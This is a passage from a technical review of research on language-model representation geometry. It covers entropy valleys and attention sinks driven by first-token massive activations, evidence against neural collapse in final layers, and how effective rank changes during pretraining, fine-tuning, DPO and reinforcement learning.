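H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

For example, take 200 tokens where the first vector is 100 times as long as the others and perpendicular to them. Then c is about 50, p is 0.98 and the entropy can't exceed 0.20. The effective rank is at most 1.2, even if the other 199 tokens point in 199 perpendicular directions. The valley also depends on the length of the text. With the same vector lengths but 10,001 tokens, c falls to 1, and the first token ensures only that the leading direction has at least half of the total.

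In Pythia 410M, the upper limit almost matched the measured entropy in the middle layers, and αR stayed small compared with M. The length of the first token's vector therefore explains nearly all of the valley there. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also ran six models on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. In each model, the valley began at the same layer for every prompt. Gemma 7B showed the same result for a different reason, as its first token's vector was long from the start and the other tokens' vectors shrank.

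An attention sink usually appears at about the same depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if tokens gave the first token an average of at least 30 per cent of their attention. In several models, the share of such heads approached 100 per cent in the middle layers. The correlation between changes in the first token's length and changes in this share was weaker, at 0.58.

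The first token's vector points in nearly the same direction in every text, so it produces a nearly constant key that the model can learn queries to match. The vector's length alone doesn't attract attention, because RMSNorm removes most differences in length before attention. The first token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends mainly to that token adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

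### Where the massive activation begins

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the sudden growth of the first token to one layer, which they call the massive emergence layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B). RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and the first token's largest values lie in coordinates with large factors. The normalisation before the feed-forward block therefore enlarges the first token more than the others. The feed-forward block then amplifies it much further, making its values several hundred times as large as in the previous layer.

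Skip connections carry the massive activation through the following layers, where its length and direction barely change. Attention sinks appear in the next layer. The effect doesn't require a special starting token, since it also occurs in Qwen3-4B, which has no beginning-of-sequence token. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B the massive activation develops in more than one stage, rather than in a single layer.

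The mechanism was tested by removing the feed-forward block's contribution to only the first token. In Llama 3 8B, doing this in the first layer kept the first token's vector at most twice as long as the others. The sinks disappeared, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In the two models with several stages, removing one stage restored only part of the entropy, and removing all of them eliminated the valley. In some cases, sinks persisted after the valley was gone, so massive activations can't be the only cause of sinks.

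The experiment gives strong evidence that massive activations lower the entropy. It is less clear how many dimensions remain without them, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give the values in bits but label the plotted quantity as normalised entropy. A value of 0.5 would mean an effective rank of about 1.4, which is still nearly one-dimensional, if it is in bits, but about 14 if it is a fraction of the maximum entropy for 200 tokens.

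A valley is therefore weak evidence that a model has compressed the information in its other tokens. Skean and colleagues had linked the valley to useful compression because middle layers gave better text embeddings than the final layer, with an average improvement of 2 to 16 per cent across 32 tasks. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) confirmed the valley but found that semantic performance was weak near its lowest point, where shared words influenced the embeddings most. The embeddings separated cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after the entropy had begun to rise.

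The valley also depends on the architecture. In *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), a model with the same width throughout had almost zero normalised entropy in its middle layers, while a model with narrower middle layers avoided the collapse.

### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues proposed in 2025 that attention sinks protect deep models from excessive mixing, the repeated averaging behind rank collapse. They derived an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another. To calculate it, they multiply the attention weights along each route between the two tokens, then add up the results. If a head gives 80 per cent of its attention to the first token, at most 20 per cent remains for the others. A route between other tokens that passes through two such heads then has a weight of at most 4 per cent.

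One test of the idea in Gemma 7B replaced a word with a near-synonym, such as "greatest" with "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens. Without the beginning-of-sequence token, the change spread much more and attention became more even. This supports the idea, although removing a token that the model expects may also disturb the model in other ways.

One attention head in Gemma shows how a sink can switch off an update. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it; otherwise, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, whose value vector is the shortest. Barbero and colleagues also predicted that sinks would be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and found both. About 80 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B had strong sinks.

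The attention sink strength that models learn may not be ideal for every task. Shi and colleagues set some of the first token's coordinates to zero before attention, choosing those with large RMSNorm factors. This weakened the sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, it raised the average score on five benchmarks by about half a percentage point without further training.

### Three stages along depth

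Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide the layers into mixing, compression and refinement stages. During mixing, in roughly the first 20 per cent of the depth, attention is broad and tokens exchange information. During compression, which continues to about 85 per cent of the depth, the massive activation is present and sinks limit the exchange. During refinement, in the last layers, many heads attend to a token's own position or the one before it, and the vectors become more similar in length.

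Lombardo and colleagues found three stages in the layers of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models. The effective rank peaked near the end of the first stage and stayed roughly level in the second, apart from a modest dip in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In deeper models, most of the additional layers belonged to the middle stage (89% in Qwen2.5 and 62% in OLMo 2). The first stage grew slowly with depth, and the last hardly grew at all.

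The two accounts have similar outlines, but their measures move in opposite directions. Matrix entropy within a prompt falls as the middle stage begins and rises near the output, whereas the effective rank of pooled tokens is high in the middle and falls near the output. Late in the network, the vectors of ordinary tokens lengthen, so the first token's vector goes from more than 1,000 times as long as theirs to less than 10 times. This raises the matrix entropy even if the ordinary tokens don't spread over more directions.

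Lombardo and colleagues found that, at the same time, the layers' updates grow up to ten times longer and use fewer directions. When they applied the model's final readout directly to vectors from the middle stage, its top choice matched the model's eventual prediction at only 3 to 10 per cent of positions, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in the last stage. The falling effective rank thus coincides with the prediction moving into directions that the readout can use. This evidence is correlational, because Lombardo and colleagues didn't intervene on the geometry.

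### Boundaries without the first token

The sharpest boundary is the start of the compression valley, and it largely disappears when an intervention prevents the massive activation. With this intervention, the entropy in Llama 3 8B didn't collapse after the first layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also limited the first token's largest coordinate in Pythia 410M. Tighter limits produced higher entropy, so the outlier coordinate accounts for at least part of the drop.

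Both interventions change the model's later computations as well as the measurement. A cleaner test would leave the model unchanged and recalculate the entropy, leaving out the first token's vector or just its outlier coordinates. If the entropy still dropped sharply, the other tokens' vectors would also have to be changing abruptly.

Measurements on last tokens exclude the first token of each text, and they show a broad rise and fall in dimensionality. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a phase transition, but they placed the end of the peak at an inflection point, which a smooth curve can also have. Joshi and colleagues found gradual changes in the residual stream. The stage boundaries of Lombardo and colleagues don't show whether the change is abrupt, because they don't come from the spectrum of the cloud. So far, the evidence for an abrupt change between layers is strong for the first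 token but weak for the rest of the text.

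## Do final-layer representations collapse onto one point per next token?

Trained language models show little sign of full collapse onto one point per next token. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) reports that in the next-to-last layer, 79 to 91 per cent of the variance lies between contexts that precede the same token. Under complete neural collapse, this share would be zero. Training may stop before the collapse is complete, or the remaining variation may carry information the model needs for its predictions.

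### Four properties and the conditions for them

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in image classifiers, in which the representations of each class shrink onto their mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and equal angles between them, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. The output weights for each class point in the same direction as its mean, and the classifier always picks the class with the nearest mean.

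The nearest-mean rule follows from the other properties. With all vectors measured from the common centre, the squared distance from a vector h to the mean of class c is

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 h·μ_c + ‖μ_c‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last if the means have equal lengths. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest h·μ_c. If the output weights are proportional to the means, that class also gets the highest score.

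Wu and Papyan list four conditions under which researchers expect this pattern, and language modelling meets none of them. The number of classes should be at most one more than the number of coordinates, because K evenly spread points need K − 1 dimensions. The 29,233 classes in TinyStories far outnumber the 1,024 coordinates of their widest models. Classes should also have the same number of examples, but the tokens in TinyStories average about 16,000 each, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

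One condition for collapse is that similar inputs belong to the same class. Over half of the TinyStories sequences start with "Once upon a time", but a comma comes next in only about three-quarters of these. Identical contexts produce identical vectors, so the same vector belongs to the comma's class and to other classes, and it can't lie on more than one class point. This also prevents the model from meeting the last condition, training past zero error towards zero loss, because even a perfect prediction after "Once upon a time" has an average loss of at least 0.56 nats. Developers also usually stop training after at most a few passes through the data.

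### Wu and Papyan's test on 230 small models

Wu and Papyan built 30 architectures with 64 to 1,024 coordinates, 1 to 12 layers and 3.4 to 205 million parameters. They trained each for 1, 3 and 10 passes through the data, with weak and strong weight decay, and grouped the final-layer vectors by next token.

They had to adapt the usual measures. The angles between the means can't all be equal, so they also measured whether the means spread evenly over a sphere, by scaling each mean to length 1 and using the logarithms of the distances between them. They compared the output weights with the means by measuring the average cosine between them and how much it varied between tokens. To test the nearest-mean rule, they counted how often it chose the same token as the model on unseen text.

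The table gives R², the share of the variation in validation loss (the loss on unseen text) that each measure accounts for. The last column comes from 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data.

| Property | With larger size and longer training | R², all models | R², 21 identical models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance around each token's mean | Falls | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Uneven spread of the means | Falls | 0.84 | 0.49 |
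| Average alignment with output weights | No consistent trend | Negligible | 0.32 |
| Variation in that alignment | Falls | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Agreement with the nearest-mean rule | Rises | 0.89 | 0.49 |

The angles between the means became less equal as model size grew, which suggests that certain pairs of tokens remained much more similar than others. The nearest-mean rule agreed with the model far more often than chance would predict, but it chose a different token at more than half of the positions.

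Size and training improve both the geometry and the predictions, so they could account for much of the high R² across all models. The 21 identical models remove this problem. Wu and Papyan ran seven tests on them. The spread of the means, the average alignment and the agreement with the nearest-mean rule remain significantly associated with validation loss after a standard correction for the number of tests. The association with the variance around the means, which is the collapse itself, has a p-value of 0.0485 before the correction and is not significant after it.

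The measure of that variance has another problem. For two tokens a and b, Wu and Papyan compute

(σ_a² + σ_b²) / (2 ‖μ_a − μ_b‖⁴)

where σ² is the variance around a token's mean. The standard version has the squared distance in the denominator instead of the fourth power. If every vector in a model became twice as long, the cloud would keep its shape, but Wu and Papyan's measure would fall to a quarter of its value. They found that the means did get longer with width and training, so longer vectors may account for part of the apparent collapse.

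*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* reports that this formula gave a misleading result in an earlier version of the paper. Variance within groups of related tokens seemed to improve 145-fold from the smallest to the largest Pythia model, but the later version attributes a factor of 64 to the difference in width. With the standard formula, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. The spread of scaled means and the agreement with the nearest-mean rule don't depend on the overall length of the vectors, so Wu and Papyan's results for these two measures are unaffected.

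The average angle between means can mislead for a different reason. The vectors from a common centre to K means always add up to zero. If they all have length r and their average cosine is c, then

0 = K r² + K(K − 1) r² c

so c = −1/(K − 1), which is exactly the value for neural collapse. Random groups in an untrained network give the same average. Only the variation between the angles shows whether the means are evenly spread, and Wu and Papyan relied mainly on this variation.

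### Where the variance lies in 14 models

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* sorts tokens into broad categories, either by clustering their means or by part of speech, and splits the variance into three parts:

total = between categories + between tokens within a category + between contexts of the same token

In 14 models spanning a hundredfold range of sizes, with GPT-2 XL as an exception, differences between categories make up 4 to 12 per cent of the total. Differences between contexts of the same token make up the 79 to 91 per cent mentioned above. In OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, these shares are about 11 and 80 per cent at the end of the main training stage, leaving about 9 per cent for differences between tokens in the same category. Before training, differences between contexts of the same token made up 98.8 per cent. Training therefore separated the tokens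 to some extent, but did not come close to reducing each one to a point.

The variance shares stay similar across model sizes, which is hard to reconcile with larger models steadily approaching collapse. But the comparison with Wu and Papyan isn't exact, because the shares give frequent tokens more weight, while Wu and Papyan's average counts every pair of tokens equally. Their calculation also assigns zero variance to a token that occurs only once, so rare tokens can look more collapsed than they are.

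Frequent tokens also tended to have means closer to the common centre in all 14 models, which is further evidence against equal lengths. Sampling error may explain part of this pattern, because a mean of few examples tends to be farther from the centre.

### Does the remaining variance carry needed information?

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* reads the remaining variance as stored information and proves a lower limit for a category of two tokens, a and b. Suppose one of the two comes next. The model's probability that it is a can be written as

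q = 1 / (1 + exp(−u·h))

up to a constant in the exponent. Here u is the difference between the output weights of a and b. If the right choice depends on the context, q has to differ between contexts, and so does h. The slope of this curve is never more than ¼, so a given spread in q requires at least four times that spread in u·h. If the length of u is at most R, this leads to

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

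D is the variance of h over all contexts of the category, q̄ is the average of q, and I is the information that the context gives about the choice. For example, if the two tokens are equally common and the context almost determines which one comes next, I is about 0.69 nats and D must be at least 2.8/R².

The paper tests the idea on GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The variance of u·h exceeded the proven minimum for all 286 pairs of tokens, was typically 21 times as large, and had a rank correlation of 0.94 with I. The spread of token means within a category correlated with the category's I in all 16 combinations of model and categorisation. When the categories were parts of speech, the information measured in one model also predicted the spread in every other model, so the result doesn't just reflect one model's geometry.

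But this floor doesn't rule out one point per next token, because D includes the distance between the two tokens' means. All contexts before a could share one vector and all contexts before b another, and D could still be above the floor. The proof shows that a whole category can't collapse to a point if the context matters for the choice within it. The variance between contexts of the same token, which is by far the largest part of the total, showed no relation to I. For categories with more than two tokens, the floor is a conjecture, and its expected value is too small to be useful at realistic category sizes.

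A simpler argument does apply to a single token. The final vector determines the model's whole prediction. A good model gives the comma a probability of about 75 per cent after "Once upon a time" and nearly 100 per cent in some other contexts, so these contexts need different vectors even when a comma follows in all of them. The required variation can be small, though. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 in half of its contexts and 0.6 in the other half. The same slope argument then gives a minimum variance of only 0.36/R². A model that expresses uncertainty correctly can't collapse completely, but this argument doesn't show that it needs most of the variance it has.

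### What happens when the conditions hold

Most long contexts occur only once in the training data, so each has a single correct next token there. A model could in principle memorise these tokens and bring its training loss close to zero. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that if neural collapse occurred, the vectors would retain nothing about the context except the correct token, yet real models represent similarities in meaning between contexts with different next tokens.

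They trained small transformers for 10,000 passes on three artificial languages in which every input has exactly one correct label:

- In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs contains a unique number, a colour word such as "dark red" and a shape word such as "small circle". The label is one of eight combinations, such as red circle.
- The second language has sentences with a subject, a verb and optional adjectives. The categories of the subject and the verb together determine the object to predict, and some categories are much more common than others.
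- The third language has nested phrases marked by brackets. The label has to match the category of one earlier word, and the structure of the phrase determines which word that is.

Zhao and colleagues computed the inner products between the final-layer vectors of all inputs and compared them with two idealised patterns. In the semantic pattern, similarity depends on the number of shared attributes, so a red circle is more similar to a red square than to a blue square. In the label pattern, only inputs with the same label are similar.

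In all three languages, the vectors first grouped by shared attributes. In some models trained on colours and shapes, the correlation with the semantic pattern came close to 1. This correlation then fell while the correlation with the label pattern rose. Larger models generally showed both changes more strongly. The early grouping remained when Zhao and colleagues compared only inputs with different labels, so it wasn't just an effect of identical labels.

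The category groups didn't always disappear completely later. In the language with nested phrases, they were still faintly visible at the end, especially in models with 8 or 16 coordinates. This language has 16 labels, so 8 coordinates are too few for a fully even arrangement.

Zhao and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a simpler model that adds up the word vectors of an input, scales the sum to length 1 and applies a linear classifier. Inputs with a word in common share that word's vector, so training on one input also moves the representations of the others. They proved that the first training step pushes the similarities towards the semantic pattern, under assumptions about the starting weights. They also proved that any optimal solution has the neural collapse pattern. Without the scaling step, the model kept the semantic pattern.

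They call the change from semantic grouping to label grouping a phase transition and define an order parameter for it. For an attribute such as colour, they divide the variance within colour groups by the variance between the groups' means, then divide the result by its value under neural collapse. Values below 1 indicate extra grouping by colour, and values near 1 indicate that only labels matter. They did not test whether the change sharpens with system size, so they use "phase transition" loosely.

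### Evidence that would decide between the explanations

Checkpoints of real models follow the pattern seen in the artificial languages only at first. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* finds that in OLMo-2-1B, the share of variance between categories rose from 0.2 to 20 per cent by about 1 billion training tokens and fell to 8 per cent by 21 billion. It then recovered to 12 per cent by 1.3 trillion and was 11 per cent at 4 trillion. Four of six Pythia sizes showed a similar recovery, but Pythia-1B did not, and the paper has no explanation for this.

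In the Pythia models, the share of variance between contexts of the same token fell to between 66 and 68 per cent within the first few hundred training steps and later rose above 83 per cent, while predictions on unseen text continued to improve. This is evidence against a steady approach to collapse that training stops too early to complete, because the share should then have kept falling. But these models saw most of their training text only once or a few times, so their checkpoints can't show what would happen after thousands of passes.

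A more decisive experiment would use an artificial language with known next-token probabilities and continue training long after the loss stops improving. In one version, each context would always have the same next token. In the other, the same context would appear with different next tokens, and a given token's probability would vary between contexts. If uncertainty about the next token sets a floor on the variance among representations of contexts that share a next token, that variance should approach zero in the first version and level off above zero in the second, at a higher value when the probabilities differ more between contexts. If collapse is just unfinished, the variance should keep falling in both. The experiment would have to control the size of the output weights, because larger weights lower the floor.

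One could train a real model with a penalty on this variance. If the variance fell substantially without worsening predictions on unseen text, most of it was unnecessary for prediction. The final layer is the best place for this test, since its vectors serve only to predict the next token. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* made its main measurements in the next-to-last layer, whose vectors also feed the last attention block, so variation there may help the model predict tokens at later positions.

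## How does dimensionality change during pretraining and fine-tuning?

Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of final-layer representations fell, rose and then fell again during pretraining in two families of open models, although prediction loss decreased almost steadily. In the one model they followed through later training, fine-tuning on example responses raised the effective rank and reinforcement learning lowered it.

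### Collapse, expansion and compression

Pretraining is the long first part of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The developers of OLMo 2 and Pythia published checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Li and colleagues analysed OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model and kept the last token's final-layer vector from each text. From these vectors, they computed the effective rank and α, the exponent that describes how fast the variances decline.

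The first stage coincides with the warm-up of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually start the rate low and raise it early in training. During the warm-up, the effective rank fell quickly as the variance concentrated in a few directions. At step 1,000, OLMo-2-7B still produced repetitive text that ignored its context. In the second stage, which Li and colleagues call "entropy-seeking", the effective rank grew two- to threefold and α fell. In the third, "compression-seeking" stage, the effective rank fell again and α rose.

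Li and colleagues describe the third stage as preserving variance along the dominant directions while contracting the others. But both measures would change in the same way if variance grew along the dominant directions and stayed the same along the others.

The sequence persisted when the researchers changed the number, length or source of the texts, and it also appeared in intermediate layers. Sampling error is unlikely to explain it, because by the 1/P rule for the participation ratio, using 15,000 texts would lower a true value of 500 only to about 484. The number of stages is less certain, because later checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B showed signs of a further expansion and compression. Li and colleagues identified the stages from the shape of the curves and did not define a numerical boundary between them.

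Song and colleagues found a similar early fall and recovery in Pythia-1.4B, although they measured the participation ratio of the tokens within each document instead of comparing different texts. They removed the first few tokens and any with unusually long vectors, so massive activations are an unlikely cause. The initial collapse also occurs in models trained on other kinds of data. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, a 2026 paper on transferring language models to time series, a network trained on time series from random weights began with nearly isotropic hidden states, but their effective rank quickly fell to a low level in almost every layer.

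*Logic Before Language* (2026) tested whether training on formal derivations before ordinary text helps a language model, and its new training runs showed the later expansion and compression again. RankMe rose and then fell during language training, but the turning point and the size of the change differed between layers. The earlier training data affected how far the compression went, with the models that had started on logical derivations reaching the lowest values.

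*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) summarises a study of Pythia models trained with different random seeds, which gives a rough timetable. Between about steps 1,000 and 10,000, representations changed quickly and began to encode linguistic information. Most benchmark improvement came between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as the representations stabilised. These periods were consistent across seeds, but the study did not use effective rank to define them, so they may not match Li and colleagues' stages.

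### Short phrases and correct answers

Li and colleagues then examined what the models learned in each stage. As a baseline for memorising short phrases, they used an "∞-gram" model. It finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data, then predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed that ending there. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the matching ending was no more than four tokens long in 72 per cent of cases and longer than eight in only 1.3 per cent, so the baseline captures mainly short phrases.

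The researchers computed the rank correlation between the probabilities that the ∞-gram model and the language model gave to the answers. In five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, this correlation rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly around when the correlation levelled off, so most of its improvement came during the compression.

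Li and colleagues conclude that models learn the statistics of short phrases during the expansion and learn to combine information over longer contexts during the compression. But the TriviaQA result has other possible explanations. Answering requires recalling a fact as well as interpreting the question, and the model may have stored more facts by then. All-or-nothing scoring can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. In the conference version of the paper, Li and colleagues are somewhat more cautious, attributing the difference between TriviaQA and SciQ to longer contexts "at least in part".

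They also call their findings "primarily correlational". Across the checkpoints of six models, the correlation of SciQ accuracy with effective rank ranged from −0.62 to −0.89, and with α from 0.54 to 0.84. Any two quantities that change over training can correlate like this, even if neither affects the other. SciQ accuracy also improved during the expansion, when the effective rank was rising, so a falling rank can't be necessary for improvement. Their one intervention on the geometry removed principal directions from models that were already trained, so it did not alter the course of training.

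*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) offers a check that doesn't depend on following one model through training. It compares 108 small models, each with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, trained separately with different amounts of data, batch sizes, weight decay and learning rates. The effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns a final representation into scores for the vocabulary, was "predictive but not deterministic" of performance. This result is about a weight matrix rather than the representations, although Li and colleagues' theory links the two.

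### Why frequent classes separate first

To explain the stages, Li and colleagues studied a linear model that a reader can follow with a few lines of algebra. Suppose there are b training texts, each belonging to one of K classes, which stand for next tokens. The matrix F has one row for each text, containing its representation in d dimensions. A d × K matrix W turns these representations into scores:

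Z = FW

A linear map produces F from the inputs, which are orthogonal unit vectors, so training on one text does not change another's representation. The model converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax and learns by minimising cross-entropy, the same loss as in language modelling.

Let P contain the predicted probabilities and Y the correct answers, with a one for each text's class and zeros elsewhere. The error is A = P − Y. For small training steps with learning rate η, gradient descent gives

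dF/dt = −ηAWᵀ

dW/dt = −ηFᵀA

From these equations it follows that FᵀF and WWᵀ always change by the same amount. If they are equal at the start, they stay equal, and F and W have the same singular values σ₁, σ₂, … along the same directions of the representation space. Each singular value then grows according to

dσᵢ/dt = η gᵢ σᵢ, with gᵢ = −uᵢᵀAvᵢ

Here uᵢ describes how the texts are arranged along direction i, and vᵢ describes how the class scores depend on that direction. The factor gᵢ measures how much the model could reduce its current error by growing in that direction.

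At the start, all classes have nearly the same predicted probability, so if K is large, the main error for each text is about −1, in the column of its correct class. If a direction represents one class with N texts, each of these texts has an entry of 1/√N in uᵢ, and adding them up gives gᵢ ≈ √N. The direction for a class with 100 texts therefore grows at ten times the rate of the direction for a class with one text. This growth is exponential, so the frequent class's direction can grow a thousandfold while the rare one doubles. Li and colleagues call this effect primacy bias and prove an upper bound on the initial growth that depends on the size of the largest class.

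In the simulation, the frequent classes first separate and the singular vectors of F and W align. The representations then spread out as predictions for these classes become more confident, and the effective rank rises. Once the model predicts the frequent classes well, most of the remaining error comes from the rare ones. Because there are fewer dimensions than classes, the rare classes can't each have a new direction, so the model separates them partly along directions already in use.

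Under the equation for σᵢ, a direction with a singular value of 10 grows ten times as much as one with a singular value of 1 if their gᵢ are equal. Li and colleagues call this advantage for directions with larger singular values "selection bias". In the simulation, σ₁ grew faster than σ₂ after about 200 steps, and the effective rank fell.

However, selection bias alone can't cause that fall. If gᵢ is equal for all directions, every singular value grows by the same percentage, so each direction keeps its share of the variance and the effective rank stays the same. Compression also requires the remaining error to favour the dominant direction. This happened in the simulation, but the theorem doesn't show that it must.

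The control experiments changed one or two ingredients at a time:

| Loss | Class frequencies | Dimensions | Result after the first separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Unequal | Fewer than classes | Expansion, then compression |
| Cross-entropy | Equal | Fewer than classes | Continued expansion |
| Cross-entropy | Unequal | 3 for 4 classes | Continued expansion |
| Squared error | Equal or unequal | As in the main simulation | Expansion that soon levels off |

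In the control, four classes fit in three dimensions because four points can form a regular tetrahedron. With squared error and unequal class frequencies, the model learned only the most frequent classes, so it never reached the point where rare classes would have to share directions.

Ordinary language models meet both conditions for compression, since some tokens are much more common than others and the vocabulary is far larger than the number of coordinates. The explanation is therefore plausible, but the controls support it only in the linear model. In real networks, texts share words and attention mixes their tokens, so training on one text does change the representations of others. The derivation also assumes a constant learning rate, whereas the first collapse in real models coincides with learning-rate warm-up. Pretraining the same model with warm-ups of different lengths would show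 whether the collapse follows the learning rate or the early learning of frequent tokens.

### Sentences with a known number of choices

Effective rank counts linear directions, so it can't show whether the number of independent features also changes during training. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured both kinds of dimension, using sentences whose variety they could control. They wrote a template for 17-word sentences about people and animals, with 50 possible words for each category. The most varied version had 12 independent choices per sentence. They reduced this to six or three by tying neighbouring words together in groups of two or four. They also made versions with the words of each sentence in random order.

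Lee and colleagues collected the last-token vectors of 10,000 sentences at every layer of three Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at successive training checkpoints. They estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and counted the principal components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance. The intrinsic dimension fell sharply before about step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, and then changed differently across layers. Scores on language and reasoning benchmarks began to rise at about the same step. Lee and colleagues call this a phase transition, but the similar timing alone is not enough evidence for that claim.

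The geometric change also appeared with ordinary text from Pythia's training collection and with shuffled sentences, so it doesn't by itself show that the model has learned to combine words into meanings. Comparing normal and shuffled sentences is more informative. Early in training, sentences with more free choices had a higher intrinsic dimension, whether or not their words were in order. Around step 1,000, this difference became small for shuffled sentences. For sentences in normal order, the gap between 12 choices and three settled at about 25 dimensions. The number of principal components did not change in this way.

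The intrinsic dimension differs by 25 while the number of choices differs by only nine, so the dimension isn't simply the number of choices. One choice among 50 words can vary a representation in several ways at once.

In the fully trained models, shuffling lowered the intrinsic dimension but raised the number of principal components. The number of components also closely tracked the size of the sentence files after compression with gzip, which shortens files by exploiting repetition, with a rank correlation of at least 0.86 in seven of nine models. Intrinsic dimension did not correlate significantly with compressed size in any of the nine. Lee and colleagues infer that the number of components reflects variety in the wording and intrinsic dimension reflects the meaning built from it.

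The training results support part of this interpretation, because the different response to shuffled sentences appears only after learning. But shuffled sentences are unfamiliar as well as meaningless, as Lee and colleagues note. A model might give many of them similar representations just because they are unfamiliar. Grammatical nonsense would be a useful further test because it keeps a familiar word order but removes most of the meaning.

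### Effective rank after pretraining

Developers adapt a pretrained model in several further steps, together called post-training. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B. Its training used three methods in turn:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses to instructions.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other.
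- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model generate its own answers and rewards those that a program can confirm, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems.

The effective rank rose steadily during the first two steps and fell steadily during the third. For DPO, Li and colleagues explain the rise through the form of the loss:

loss = −ln [ exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) ]

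The values r_w and r_l measure how much more probable the preferred and rejected responses have become since DPO began. The DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss, which trains a network to tell a matching item from a non-matching one. In image models, contrastive training tends to raise the effective rank as the network learns more features that separate the items. A similar rise is therefore plausible in language models trained with DPO, but DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses, not their representations.

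Li and colleagues suggest that the expansion during supervised fine-tuning reflects memorised examples and makes a model less robust to other kinds of text. To test this, they fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on a collection of dialogues from Anthropic. Starting from a later checkpoint gave a lower loss on unseen dialogues from the same collection, while the loss on a different collection, AlpacaFarm, levelled off or rose slightly. They also compared these models with copies fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm. With longer pretraining, the share of cases in which a language model judge preferred the Anthropic-tuned version fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

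The original model's effective rank rose across these checkpoints, so higher rank was associated with greater sensitivity to the fine-tuning data. But the experiment varied the length of pretraining, which changes much more than the rank. The rise also fits poorly with a simple sequence that ends in compression, since SciQ accuracy in the same model correlated with lower effective rank. A different range of checkpoints or another expansion late in pretraining could explain the discrepancy.

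### Reinforcement learning and the variety of answers

A model that samples its answers at random can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The measure pass@k is the probability of at least one correct answer in k attempts. Li and colleagues generated N = 512 answers to each problem in AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. If c of them are correct, the estimate for one problem is

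pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction is the probability that all k answers are wrong when one draws them from the 512 without replacement.

After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, Tülu scored higher than its DPO starting point on pass@16 but lower on pass@256. An intermediate checkpoint also scored higher than the final one on pass@256. This can happen when training concentrates success on fewer problems. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem per attempt, its pass@16 is about 15 per cent and its pass@256 about 92 per cent. If training then raises that chance to 50 per cent for half of the problems and lowers it to zero for the rest, both scores become about 50 per cent.

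Li and colleagues connect the loss of variety with the fall in effective rank. But they measured rank on web text and variety on attempted mathematical solutions, so the results don't show that the solutions themselves came to occupy fewer directions. The loss of variety is also part of a wider dispute. According to a summary in *Capsule Lens* (2026), some studies find that this kind of reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce, while others find that prolonged training adds new abilities.

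*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) provides independent evidence for the fall in rank. It compares three Qwen models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters before and after post-training. The models read sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that generates visible tokens from unobserved states. After post-training, the effective rank in the later half of each network was 12 to 19 per cent lower. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the released models had gone through their developers' whole post-training procedure.

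The paper also applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, directly to two of the pretrained models, and the effective rank fell in every run. The fall therefore doesn't require an earlier expansion through supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The runs also make it hard to equate a lower rank with lost information. Information about the hidden state that has no bearing on the next token came to account for a larger share of the variance under some training conditions and a smaller share under others, although the effective rank fell in all of them.

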